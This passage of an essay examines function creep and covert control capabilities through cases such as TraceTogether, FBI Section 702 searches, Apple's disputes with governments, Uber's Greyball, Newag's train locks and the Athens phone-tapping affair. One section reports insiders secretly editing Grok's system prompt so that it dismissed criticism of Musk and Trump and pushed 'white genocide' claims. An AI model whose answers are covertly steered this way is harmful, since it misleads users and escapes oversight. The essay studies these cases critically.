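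On 4 January 2021 Desmond Tan, a junior home affairs minister, told Singapore's parliament that the police could obtain data from TraceTogether, the country's Covid-19 contact-tracing system, for criminal investigations under the Criminal Procedure Code. By then nearly 80% of residents had the app or a token. Vivian Balakrishnan, another minister, had promised that the data would be used only for contact tracing. On 5 January he told parliament that he had not thought of the code when he made that promise. The police had already used their power once, in a murder case.

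On 2 February parliament passed a law limiting police use to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. Officials who misused the data could face up to two years in prison. In February 2023, after winding the programme down, the government announced that it had deleted the data, except what related to the murder case.

Nobody had extended the system or given the police new powers before the admission. The code already applied, and only the public's understanding of the system's purpose changed. The February law allowed more than the minister had promised, but less than the police could legally do in January.

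TraceTogether also shows that a sincere promise may offer little protection. If Balakrishnan's explanation is true, he deceived no one, but he did not control the power that overrode his promise. Singapore deserves credit for eventually deleting the data, because that ended the risk that somebody would find yet another use for it.

### Section 702: searching a foreign collection for Americans

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies and without a warrant for each target. The government may not target Americans this way, but it does collect their conversations with targets. The FBI can then search its share of the material for an American's name, phone number or email address.

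According to the intelligence agencies' annual statistics, the FBI ran about 2.96 million searches for Americans in the year to November 2021. That fell to about 119,000 the following year, 57,000 the year after and 5,500 in the year to November 2024. The 2021 figure was higher than normal because much of it came from an investigation into foreign hackers, in which the FBI searched for possible victims in bulk.

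Some of the searches broke the FBI's own rules. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court called the problems "persistent and widespread" in an April 2022 opinion, which the government published a year later. Press reports on the opinion put the number of improper searches at more than 278,000. FBI staff had searched for people suspected of taking part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, people arrested during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, and about 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

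The searches for donors are best described as misuse, because the rules already forbade them. The routine, permitted searches are a better candidate for function creep, because Congress authorised a programme aimed at foreigners and it came to be used to look up Americans. The FBI would dispute that, with some justification, because the court had approved rules allowing such searches, and some of the searches protect the people searched for, such as the hackers' possible victims. The disagreement is over what the system's proper activity was, as it generally is under Koops's definition.

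The fall in the number of searches is at least as informative as the abuses. In 2021 and 2022 the FBI changed its software so that staff had to choose to include Section 702 data, which the system had previously searched by default. It also required a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. These steps made searching more work, and the number of searches fell steeply after the FBI introduced them, although the end of the hacking investigation accounts for some of the drop. This is Volokh's mechanism in reverse, and it suggests that heavy reuse is not inevitable even when the FBI keeps the data.

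In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 and banned most searches meant solely to find evidence of a crime. A proposal to require warrants for searches for Americans' communications failed in the House of Representatives in a 212–212 tie. Congress renewed the programme for only two years, so its future came up for decision again in April 2026.

### Nobody has counted the systems that stayed put

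Cases like these show that function creep happens, but not how often, because people have little reason to write about a database that only ever serves its original purpose. Scholars wrote about the Danish database because its use had changed, and TraceTogether made international news because a minister had to take back a promise.

Selective reporting can make function creep look much more common than it is. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 data systems take on a serious new purpose within ten years. If scholars write about half of those 100 and one in a hundred of the other 900, they will publish 50 cases of creep and nine of restraint. A reader who relied on those publications would conclude that about 85% of systems creep, when the true figure is 10%.

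Published cases can also understate function creep, because unnoticed cases go unpublished and Koops's definition includes being hard to notice. When owners hide their controls, the missing cases of creep could outnumber the missing cases of restraint. The findings also depend on when a researcher looks. A researcher who surveyed Swedish law in 2006 would have recorded a limit that had lasted more than thirty years, but would have had to record its failure a year later.

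The literature has few numbers to correct for any of this. Bøge and Lauritsen complain that scholars seldom test the idea empirically. Dahl and Sætnan describe their own article as not data-driven, although it draws on government documents, parliamentary debates and interviews. In the title of his contribution to the Dutch theme issue, De Vries asks how likely function creep is. According to the summary in Justitiële verkenningen, he answers that it is a structural part of how policy develops, which may explain why it happens but does not give a rate. The title of Ralf Poscher and Michael Kilchling's essay in a collection from Verfassungsblog (2023) still called for empirically based monitoring of state surveillance.

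Even when it is well documented that one policy followed another, the cause remains uncertain. Volokh notes that gun confiscation followed gun registration in England, New York City and Australia, but admits that nobody can be sure registration helped cause it. He suggests that researchers also study cases where a slippery slope seemed likely but the later step never followed.

Some systems have even shrunk. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain for keeping the DNA of people it had never convicted. According to Skinner and Wienroth's *Was this an ending*, a British minister told parliament in December 2012 that the authorities had destroyed about 7,753,000 DNA samples associated with the national police database. The database itself survived.

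The second premise, that pressure to reuse a capability "will come", is therefore too strong as a general statement. The evidence suggests that such pressure leads to reuse often enough that a builder should plan for it, and that reuse can begin within months, as it did on Bornholm. The evidence is not enough to estimate a yearly probability. Nearly all of it also concerns public bodies and stored data, so applying it to a hidden control inside a private company requires further judgement.

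A better estimate would need a list of systems drawn up at launch, before anyone knew which would take on new purposes. The contact-tracing apps of 2020 are good candidates, since dozens of governments introduced them within a few months and made similar promises about privacy. A researcher could record each promise, find out who used the data and for what, and count the apps whose operators kept their promises.

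## When governments compel a company to use what it has built

Most of the systems in the research on function creep belonged to governments from the start. A government can also use a private company's system by ordering the company to assist it, which is known as compelled assistance. The company may have to comply even if it objects to the new use.

### Why an existing capability is easier to commandeer

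The leading American case dates from 1977. The FBI wanted the New York Telephone Company to help it install a pen register, a device that records the numbers somebody dials, but the company refused to help fully. The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders in support of their other decisions. The Supreme Court said that courts may not impose unreasonable burdens on third parties, but it found the burden here small. Complying took minimal effort and did not disrupt the company's business. The company also regularly used pen registers to check bills and detect fraud.

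A company that already has the tool will find it hard to argue that an order to use it is too burdensome. A company without it can point to the engineering time and the risk to other customers, or tell the court that it cannot comply. Congress wrote a version of this defence into a 1994 law that requires telephone carriers to design their networks to allow wiretapping. A carrier does not have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt them, so a carrier that never kept the key is exempt from this duty.

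Besides the burden on the company, courts consider how closely the company is connected to the investigation, whether its help is necessary, and whether another law limits what they can order.

### The microphone in the car

In the early 2000s some luxury cars had a built-in cellular link to a call centre, for directions, breakdowns and emergencies. If somebody stole the car, the owner could ask the company that ran the service to switch on a recovery mode. The company signalled the car, the car phoned an operator, and the operator could hear the people inside, who did not know the line was open.

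The FBI realised that this could also be used to bug a suspect's car. A federal court in Nevada ordered the company to help for thirty days, and the company did. It resisted the next order, lost, and complied with later ones while contesting them. The government expected to seek similar orders for other cars.

The company won its appeal in the Ninth Circuit by two votes to one, but the majority opinion, *In re* (Berzon, 2003), rejected most of its arguments. The wiretap law obliges communications providers, landlords and any "other person" in a similar position to assist. The judges held that the company was a provider, and also an "other person" because it served the target and was "uniquely situated" to help the FBI listen. Only this company could put the car into recovery mode, so the law covered it partly because it had this capability.

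The company won because using the recovery mode to eavesdrop disabled the car's other services. Pressing the emergency button only sent a tone down the open line, and the FBI agent on the other end might not be listening. The wiretap law allowed only "a minimum of interference" with the customer's service, and the majority held that a complete shutdown was too much.

Judge Richard Tallman dissented. He read "minimum" as the least interference possible in the circumstances, and noted that nobody had shown the people in the car had tried to use the service. The operator only had to activate the microphone and transfer the call. The company had argued that customers might stay away if they learned of the eavesdropping, but the trial court had found too little evidence of an unreasonable burden.

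Berzon wrote in a footnote to the majority opinion that the company might be able to redesign the system so that the FBI could listen without disrupting the other services. The wiretap law, unlike the 1994 law for telephone carriers, did not require such a redesign. Stanford CIS's *Auto communications systems permit secret eavesdropping* (2003) relayed a New York Times report on the ruling and concluded that the ruling left the door "wide open" to wiretaps of this kind.

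The company's only successful defence therefore depended on the emergency button not working in recovery mode. Its engineers had a good reason to make the button work, since a thief's hostage might need it. That change could have removed the defence even if the engineers never thought about wiretaps.

### One iPhone or many

In December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, killed 14 people and injured 22 in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone Farook's employer had issued to him, but could not unlock it. On 16 February 2016 Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym used the All Writs Act to order Apple to help. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the order required Apple to remove the limit on passcode guesses and the function that erased the phone after too many wrong ones, and Apple might have to write custom software to do it. The FBI could then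 have tried every passcode by computer. The order called for software that would run only on this phone, and let Apple do the work on its own premises.

Apple had no such software and estimated that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks to make it. That is 12 to 40 person-weeks of work for the first phone. Adapting the finished software to a second phone would presumably take far less. Apple could destroy the software after each use, but then it would have to repeat the work for the next order.

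ABA Journal's *Apple moves to vacate court order requiring it to develop software* quotes Apple's motion against the order, in which the company predicted that another prosecutor would seek a similar order within days. "Once the floodgates open, they cannot be closed," Apple wrote. The government called the wider debate about back doors "a diversion". It added, in a passage quoted in The Intercept's *The Seven Most Vitriolic Passages in DOJ’s Response to Apple* (2016), that Apple "desperately needs" the case not to be about "one isolated iPhone".

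The order concerned one phone, but Apple's prediction was well founded. That month, Cyrus Vance, the Manhattan district attorney, said his office had 175 iPhones it could not open. Federal prosecutors in Brooklyn were already seeking Apple's help with a phone in a drug case.

The government also argued that Apple should have to obey because it "retains the technical ability to comply", according to the extracts in BrokeAndBroker's *READ FULL-TEXT Apple Inc Motion To Vacate*. This argument equates being able to make a tool with already having it. But only Apple could sign software so that an iPhone would accept it.

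The Brooklyn phone was different because it ran an older operating system whose lock Apple could already bypass. By the government's count, Apple had done this for at least 70 other phones. It objected only after the judge, James Orenstein, asked for its views. On 29 February, Orenstein (2016) refused the government's request. He concluded that the All Writs Act did not authorise the order, and that he would have used his discretion to refuse it even if it had. An important part of his reasoning was that Congress had considered similar duties but had not imposed this one on companies like Apple.

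So a company can have a capability and still defeat an order to use it. But Orenstein's ruling did not bind other judges, and Apple had already unlocked dozens of phones without a public fight. In 2014, Apple changed the encryption on newer phones so that it could no longer extract their data, which is why the FBI needed new software for Farook's phone.

No higher court decided whether the government could compel Apple to help unlock the phones. The day before the California hearing, the government announced that an outside party had shown it a possible way into the phone. A week later it had the data and withdrew its request. Prosecutors dropped the Brooklyn appeal in April, after someone gave them the passcode. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had not pursued every option before going to court. The FBI had not needed Apple's help, but it could not be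 sure of finding a contractor who could unlock the next phone.

### The scanner that Apple abandoned

Apple's next dispute was over a capability it had designed itself. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones in the United States would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. The phone would turn each photo into a hash, a short code that usually stays the same when somebody resizes or slightly edits the picture. It would then compare the hash with a list of hashes from child-protection organisations.

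The phone would attach an encrypted voucher to each uploaded photo without learning whether the photo matched. Apple could read the vouchers for matching photos only once an account had about 30 matches. Apple's staff would then check the images, close the account and report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

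Critics objected less to this use than to how easily Apple could change it. The software matched codes regardless of what the pictures showed, so a government could have the same phones search for protest posters by getting the posters' codes onto the list. Apple had disclosed the scanner, but phone owners could not read the list. Apple had good reason to hide it, since offenders could have used it to test their collections.

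Apple said its list would include only codes supplied by at least two organisations in different countries. Every phone would get the same list, and Apple would publish a fingerprint of it so that outsiders could detect a different list on one person's phone. Staff would review matches before reporting anyone. Apple also promised to refuse any government demand to add other kinds of images.

The common list was a safeguard against secretly singling out one person. It did less to stop a government from widening the search for everybody, because outsiders could see that the list had changed but not what Apple had added. Apple's promise to refuse government demands was weaker still, because a law could override it, as happened with TraceTogether. Apple also had a record of accommodating governments where it wanted to do business. In mainland China, for example, a local company runs iCloud and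 stores customers' photos inside the country.

Apple paused the plan after a month and abandoned it in December 2022. It gave a fuller explanation in an August 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a campaign group that wanted Apple to detect such images. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new openings. He also warned of a "slippery slope of unintended consequences", because scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance".

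Apple promised to refuse government demands to widen the scanner's list. Two years later, it treated the prospect of such demands as a reason not to build the scanner. It may also have had other reasons, including the damage to its reputation. Because Apple never deployed the scanner, nobody can know whether governments would have tried to widen the list or whether Apple would have given in.

### Britain's notice to Apple

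On the day it dropped the scanner, Apple announced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud. By default, Apple holds the keys to its customers' backups and photos and can decrypt them when it receives a valid legal order. With the new setting on, the keys for most data exist only on the user's devices, so Apple can no longer decrypt that data.

In January 2025 the British government ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. It did so under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which lets ministers give a company a "technical capability notice". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* that such a notice can make a company change how its service works so that the authorities can get data. The company needs permission to reveal the notice.

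Apple withdrew the setting from Britain in February 2025. It repeated that it had never built a back door or master key, but according to The Record, the law would have prohibited it from citing a notice as the reason. Martin (2026) writes in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that Apple appears to have complied in effect by withdrawing the setting.

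The first notice covered Americans' data as well as Britons', according to *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Britain dropped it after months of negotiation with the Trump administration, and a second notice applied only to British customers. Reuters dates the second notice to July, but the Financial Times had reported in October 2025 that the government issued the new order that September.

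Apple's first legal challenge ended because of what the judges called a change of circumstances, and Apple brought another in July 2026. On 19 November, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance powers, confirmed publicly that Apple had received a notice (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). It did not decide whether the notice was lawful or reveal what the notice required. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple argues, among other things, that ministers cannot use this power to regulate the security a company offers its customers.

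New users in Britain still could not turn on the setting as of 21 November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), a compilation by the website anoni.net. Apple had told existing users they would have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, but had set no deadline. The setting remained available in other countries.

A government spokesperson said that Apple had lawfully helped the police and intelligence agencies for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". On this view, Apple's past access to its customers' data sets the standard for what it must be able to do now. If the tribunal accepts this view, a company that builds a capability the authorities come to rely on may never be allowed to dismantle it.

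Apple's response was at least visible. It could have left the setting on the screen while secretly keeping British users' keys. Instead, everyone in Britain lost the option, including people with good reason to want it, but they know they lost it and can store their data elsewhere.

### Warrants, judges and victims

The British government compares online data to a suspect's home, car or parcels, all of which the police can search with a judge's permission. It also says it never has direct access to a company's systems. Even with a notice in place, the agencies need separate legal authority to read a particular person's backups. American wiretaps have strict conditions too. In the in-car case, the FBI had to show probable cause and explain why it needed to listen this way, and each order expired after thirty days.

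Britain also requires a senior judge, called a judicial commissioner, to approve a notice before ministers give it to a company. Under the argument against covert capabilities, building one should be scrutinized separately from using it. The British approval comes closer to this than anything in the American cases, where judges considered one car or one phone at a time. But the commissioner decides in secret, and the people whose security is at stake cannot put their case.

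Some victims have a strong interest in access. Relatives of people killed in San Bernardino supported the government in court. In 2023 Apple sent the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children 267 reports of suspected abuse material, while Google sent about 1.47 million. These figures suggest that Apple would find much more if it looked, although they do not measure how much abuse material each company stores, since Google scans uploads far more widely and one investigation can produce many reports. In December 2024 a woman whose abuse as a small child had been photographed sued Apple for announcing a way to find such images and then abandoning it.

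The government's spokesperson argued that such decisions belong with elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". A company that designs its product to prevent all access does decide, for everyone, that even a well-founded warrant will fail. That is a good reason for legislators to debate what companies must be able to do, but a weaker reason for a secret order to one company.

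A British judge can refuse a bad British warrant but cannot stop another government from demanding the same access from Apple, which sells phones almost everywhere. Security specialists add that outsiders may exploit any such access. The governments' case is therefore stronger for data a company can already read for its own purposes than for data it could reach only by weakening the protection of everyone who uses the product.

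### Can a government simply order the tool from scratch?

Declining to build a capability may protect nobody if a government can later make the company build it. American history gives this objection some support. In 1970 the Ninth Circuit ruled that courts could not use the wiretap law to make a telephone company help, and Congress changed the law within months. In 1994 it required carriers to design their networks for surveillance. In Britain, section 253 already lets ministers demand new capabilities.

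Even so, not building the capability changed what governments got. Apple could open its older phones, and did so dozens of times with little public attention. When the FBI needed new software, its request led to six weeks of public argument, and some Apple engineers told the New York Times that they might refuse the work or resign. The FBI got into the phone another way, and Apple never wrote the tool that other prosecutors were waiting for. A skilled contractor can still break into a particular phone, but that costs money each time and doesn't require Apple to maintain a way in for every later request.

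Britain's case is less encouraging because the government could still make British users lose the protection, even though Apple had no keys to hand over. American users kept it, partly because the US government intervened. A small company without a powerful ally, or one that could not afford to withdraw a feature, might have had to build the access and keep it secret. Declining to build a capability helps more where courts weigh the burden in public than where ministers can order new tools in secret.

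Similarly, if an AI company already has a hidden way to weaken answers to requests that a classifier flags, an official can ask it to add one account to the rule. If it has only a visible fallback, someone would first have to build a hidden version that works, and the company could cite failures like those of Anthropic's early prototypes as evidence of how burdensome that would be. It might also have a stronger legal objection than Apple did, because the American cases concern access to information, and none establishes that a court can order a company to change what a model tells someone.

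## When owners and insiders turn a hidden control to new uses

A company needs nobody's permission to put its hidden control to a new use, whereas a government that wants to use it has to make a demand, which the company can contest. A manager can use the tool on someone new, and often only the staff who know about it can object.

Commercial threats, public crises and the wishes of superiors can all create pressure to put a hidden control to new uses. A commercial threat, such as a regulator who may shut the company out of a city, affects the whole business. Engineers, managers and lawyers may all support the new use, and they have a reason to do so for as long as the threat lasts. A public crisis creates pressure faster and makes objections look irresponsible, but it does not always lead to wider use. After the murder of Olof Palme, for example, Swedish inquiries refused to widen preventive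 phone tapping. Employees also respond to what a superior wants, or what they think the superior wants.

Some insiders act only for personal reasons. In 2013 the inspector general of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic eavesdropping, reported 12 cases of deliberate misuse since 2003 to Senator Charles Grassley. In one, a member of the armed forces searched six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access. An audit found the searches within days.

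### Uber's Greyball

Greyball let Uber, the ride-hailing company, show chosen riders a false version of its app. It was part of a programme called "violation of terms of service" (VTOS). According to the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017), Uber created VTOS to exclude people it thought were using or targeting its service improperly. Uber's examples included competitors who wanted to disrupt its business and people who might physically harm its drivers. Like Anthropic with its hidden limits, Uber could cite terms of service that its targets were supposedly breaking.

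Uber then used the tool on officials who were investigating the company. Fortune (2017) describes how, when Uber entered a new market, staff identified these officials by watching how people behaved in the app, tracing credit cards to the police, and drawing digital boundaries around municipal offices. The officials then saw "ghost cars" that did not exist, or could not get a ride at all. Uber's general counsel had approved Greyball, and the company used these methods in Portland, Boston and Las Vegas, and in countries including France, Australia, China and South Korea.

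The New York Times exposed Uber's use of Greyball on 3 March 2017, drawing on documents from four current and former employees. It reported that Uber was already using Greyball to hide its cars from competitors when its engineers saw that the same methods would work against law enforcement. They wrote a guide and sent it to managers in more than a dozen countries. The reuse came quickly, since VTOS began as early as 2014 and Uber was using Greyball on Portland's officials by that December.

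Greyball's original purpose was loose enough that Uber could easily extend it to inspectors, treating them as one more group of people misusing the app. An inspector who books a ride to gather evidence is not an ordinary customer, and Uber's public defence of the tool mentioned opponents who worked with officials on secret stings. A legal review should catch a change like this, but Uber's most senior lawyer approved the tool.

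Portland's audit gives the most detail about a single city. Uber started operating there without permits in December 2014. It tagged 17 accounts, 16 of which the city later linked to government officials, and between 5 and 19 December it blocked 29 ride requests, all from three people. One city employee swore in an affidavit that they had booked four Ubers at a concert hall within half an hour and that the driver had cancelled each time. The city filed the affidavit in its lawsuit against Uber, so it had evidence of Greyball in its own court papers for more than two years before the Times explained the cancellations.

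The lawsuit led Uber to stop operating in Portland on 21 December, but Uber left the tags in place until 24 April 2015, when a pilot scheme gave it a permit. The scheme's rules explicitly banned companies from blocking officials. The permit removed Uber's main reason for using Greyball in Portland just as the city prohibited it, and it is impossible to tell which mattered more.

After the exposure, Portland looked for signs that Uber had continued. Inspectors book some checks through the app and do others by walking up to drivers waiting at the airport. If Uber was sending only its best drivers to known inspectors, it should have done better on the booked checks. The city found no marked difference. It also found nothing suspicious in customers' complaints, but acknowledged that this did not prove Uber had stopped.

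Five days after the Times article, Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, announced that the company would no longer use Greyball against officials. He said it would take time to enforce the ban fully because of the way Uber had set up its systems. Uber kept the technology, which he said it also used to test new features, run promotions and prevent fraud. According to the audit, VTOS was still running in April 2017, mostly outside the United States.

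The official consequences were slight. Fortune's *Portland Says Uber Used Dirty Tricks* (2017) reported that Portland closed its investigation in September without imposing a penalty, although the audit had recommended fines or the loss of a permit for any company that tried to deceive officials in future. Federal prosecutors in California also opened an inquiry but do not appear to have charged anyone over Greyball.

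Portland also sent a survey to 60 other agencies. Of the 17 that replied, seven had suspected a ride-hailing company of using such software and four said they had evidence of it. These figures are weak evidence of how common the practice was, because most agencies did not answer and those that did had just read about the software, which could have led them to blame it for any ride that never came.

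### The Newag trains

The Polish company Newag makes electric trains called Impuls. In 2022 several of them would not start after an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), had serviced them for Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional operator. SPS asked members of Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, to find out why.

The researchers found code that disabled the trains when they appeared to be in a competitor's workshop. iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks*, an article from a company that campaigns for the right to repair, describes how the lock changed. An early version disabled any train that had stood idle for ten days. It also disabled two trains still waiting to go to SPS, which made it hard to believe Newag's explanation that SPS had broken the others. Newag got the two trains running without saying what it had fixed.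 The researchers later examined them and found that the limit had risen to 21 days. By this account, Newag had also added a check of the train's GPS position against the locations of known workshops. One batch of trains shut down when passing through the station at Mińsk Mazowiecki, leaving passengers stranded.

The lock made an honest workshop, SPS, look incompetent. Koleje Dolnośląskie concluded that SPS did not know how to service modern trains and sent the trains back to Newag, which charged an additional fee, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish manufacturer accused of programming failures into its trains* (2023). SPS had to pay 2 million zloty (about €462,000) in penalties. Michał Kowalczyk, one of the researchers, told iFixit that Newag had been charging about €25,000 to unlock a train.

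Newag denies adding the code and has suggested that hackers put it there. Newag (2025) wrote that it could not be responsible for faults caused by unauthorised interference, and accused the researchers of endangering passengers. But *Newag admits* (rysiek, 2024) reported that the company had already conceded in court that the researchers did not modify the software. According to iFixit, this concession could help Newag legally, because European law allows people to take software apart to fix errors, and Newag argues that researchers who changed nothing cannot have fixed anything. The concession makes the researchers unlikely suspects, but it does not settle who wrote the lock.

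Newag is suing SPS and three of the researchers in two cases. It is seeking about 6.5 million zloty in Warsaw over copyright and unfair competition, and 5.1 million in Gdańsk over unfair competition and damage to its personal rights, a Polish legal category that includes reputation. The Warsaw case opened in August 2024. In May 2026 both cases were still at an early stage, according to mBank's analyst report for investors, *Backlog pewny, pipeline obiecujący* (2026).

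Prosecutors in Kraków are separately investigating whether somebody deceived the users of several dozen Newag trains at their expense, the Polish National Prosecutor (2024) told parliament. A year later, the deputy justice minister, Myrcha (2025), wrote that one of the investigation's main aims was to identify whoever had introduced the restrictions. At that point, the evidence did not justify a charge of endangering the public.

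Even if the researchers are right about everything, this was not reuse, because the lock would have served Newag's commercial interests from the start and the later versions would only have made it better at that. The case is good evidence that a manufacturer can hide a control and blame its victims for the results, but it does not support the premise that a control built for a decent purpose will later serve a worse one.

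The Newag case also suggests that exposure may do little harm to the owner's business. mBank reported that no customer had made a claim against Newag over the alleged restrictions and that the company had lost no contracts. Newag's revenue rose by half in 2025, to about 2.4 billion zloty. The company sells mainly to Polish public operators, and mBank says it has no real domestic competition in locomotives. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, could switch to another model within minutes, which may partly explain why it changed course so quickly.

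### Grok's instructions

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore all sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said on X that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He said that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk was not involved. The company removed the line after users pointed it out.

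On 14 May, Grok's account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects, such as baseball. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had often promoted the claim that white people there were being persecuted. xAI said that at about 3.15 that morning, California time, someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person, but said they had bypassed its review process for prompt changes.

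xAI promised stricter checks on changes and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts, which lets outsiders read the instructions but not confirm that the live service uses them.

These cases fit the definition of a covert control capability only loosely, because both changes went into a prompt that all users of the product shared. They are more useful as evidence of how few people a change needs, since by xAI's account one person was enough each time. Greyball involved engineers, a senior lawyer and managers in many cities, whereas someone with the right access can rewrite a system prompt in minutes.

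xAI had an obvious interest in blaming a single employee, and nobody outside the company has been able to check its explanation. If a manager asked for one of the changes, the number rises to two, which is hardly more reassuring. Nor does the February change require an order from above. The line protected the company's owner, and an employee could easily have guessed that this would be welcome.

Both changes were also clumsy. Users found the first because xAI had left the prompt easy to read, and the second because Grok kept raising South Africa when nobody had asked. A slight change in how the model described one politician might have gone unnoticed for months.

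### Does the pressure prevail?

Uber's need to avoid inspectors was predictable. According to the Portland audit, ride-hailing companies routinely entered new cities without the regulators' consent, so they were bound to meet officials who wanted to stop them. When an owner's business plan brings it into conflict with people its tool can target, it will probably face pressure to use the tool on them. A single employee's enthusiasm or politics, as in the Grok case, is much harder to foresee. As with function creep, nobody has counted the owners who resisted this pressure.

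Companies depend on people who can refuse, resign or talk to a reporter, which is one reason for optimism. Four insiders exposed Greyball, and some Apple engineers said they might resign rather than write the software the FBI wanted. Government officials can refuse too. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to collect certain communications without the court orders that the law normally required. According to a 2009 report by the inspectors general of five agencies, Justice Department lawyers concluded in March 2004 that part of the programme lacked a sound legal basis. James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused to certify it, and the White House renewed it without him. Comey, the FBI director Robert Mueller and several others prepared to resign, and Bush agreed to changes.

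But the programme had been running for more than two years by then, and much of it continued. The public learned of it only in December 2005. The officials who forced the changes were also among the most powerful in the government, and their resignations would have been a political disaster in an election year, whereas a junior engineer who resigns may be easy to replace.

Leaks also tend to come late. Greyball's exposure led Uber to stop using it against officials elsewhere, but by then Uber had not used it in Portland for about two years. Someone who refuses to help can prevent the harm, but only if the owner needs that person's help.

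A hidden tool is much more likely to be exposed when many people know about it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows has a 2% chance per year of telling a reporter. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one talks within a year is about 64% with 50 people and about 4% with two. Real colleagues do not decide independently, because they share loyalties and fears, and a lawyer's approval may reassure all of them at once. Even a large group can therefore stay silent for longer than these figures imply.

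Staff resistance is therefore a better check on a company-wide scheme like Greyball than on a change that one person can make alone. The person who rewrote Grok's prompt in May did not need to persuade any colleagues. They could only notice the result and undo it, which they did within about a day because it was so conspicuous.

Another objection is that a determined owner would have built the tool anyway. If the researchers are right, Newag did, and a policy of never building hidden controls for good purposes would not have prevented it. Uber might well have done the same. It expected inspectors in many cities, so software for avoiding them could have been worth developing even if it had never needed to protect its drivers.

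Portland would hardly have justified building Greyball. Uber blocked only 29 requests from three people there over two weeks, and the city's lawsuit still forced it to stop operating. But with Greyball already running, tagging another 17 accounts took very little effort. Even if Uber would eventually have deceived some regulator without a ready-made tool, having one probably increased the number of places where it did so.

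The objection is weaker for an insider acting alone. Someone who can edit a live system prompt may do it on impulse, but the same person would be much less likely to spend weeks building a hidden control, and colleagues would have more time to notice. A chatbot company can hardly do without a system prompt, though, so the practical choice there is how many people must approve a change to it.

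## When outsiders take over a hidden control

An employee with the right access can misuse a hidden control in minutes. An outsider has to break in first, but the control can make breaking in more worthwhile. It provides in one place access that an intruder would otherwise have to gain piece by piece. A telephone exchange's wiretapping function, for example, gives access to every line the exchange serves. The rest of the system treats the control's commands as legitimate, so an intruder who can issue them has fewer defences to defeat. The builders have also designed the control so that the people it affects don't notice it, which is useful to spies as well as the police.

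### The Greek prime minister's phone

In early 2003, Vodafone Greece upgraded its telephone exchanges with Ericsson software that included a function for police wiretaps. Ericsson also sold a management program in which staff entered each tap a court had authorised. With both programs, an auditor could compare the taps running with those staff had entered, and any mismatch would suggest an illegal tap. Vodafone had not bought the management program, so its auditors could not make this comparison.

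*The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, uses parliamentary testimony and technical documents to reconstruct the intrusion. In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed their own software in three exchanges. The software used the dormant function to copy calls to mobile phones that the intruders controlled. It kept its own list of targets and hid itself from the technicians' routine checks. The roughly 100 targets included the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and his wife; the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice; the mayor of Athens; peace activists; and an employee of the American embassy.

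The tapping lasted about seven months and was discovered because the intruders made a mistake. On 24 January 2005 they updated their software, which stopped some text messages from getting through. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate the failures, and on 4 March Ericsson reported that it had found unauthorised software.

Vodafone's response made the intruders harder to catch. On 8 March, its chief executive ordered technicians to remove the software before anyone had tried to locate the phones receiving the copied calls. Later that year, the company wiped access logs during an upgrade and destroyed visitors' sign-in books under its normal retention rules. A Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006.

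When Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote in 2007, nobody had identified the intruders, found any recordings or established how many calls they had listened to. One popular theory blamed an American spy agency. Vodafone's head of network planning had died in an apparent suicide the day after the software was removed, but investigators had found no link between his death and the wiretapping. They also didn't know whether the intruders had inside help. If a Vodafone employee led the operation, it would count as reuse rather than capture, though the prime minister's phone would have been tapped in either case.

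Writing the intruders' software, about 6,500 lines of code, took rare knowledge of Ericsson's exchanges. But the intruders did not have to invent a way to copy live calls, because Ericsson had already built a function for this, which lay dormant. *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* (Spinellis, 2007) reports that the security researchers Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin drew the same lesson, that interception functions in a network invite abuse. Bellovin also stressed the importance of logs and sound procedures, and Vodafone was badly short of both.

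### How an intruder changed the lock at Juniper

The American company Juniper Networks makes equipment that protects private networks. Its NetScreen devices also encrypt traffic, for example between two offices of the same company. This encryption depends on random numbers that an eavesdropper cannot predict. In October 2008 Juniper released a version of the devices' operating system that used Dual EC, a random-number generator the NSA had designed.

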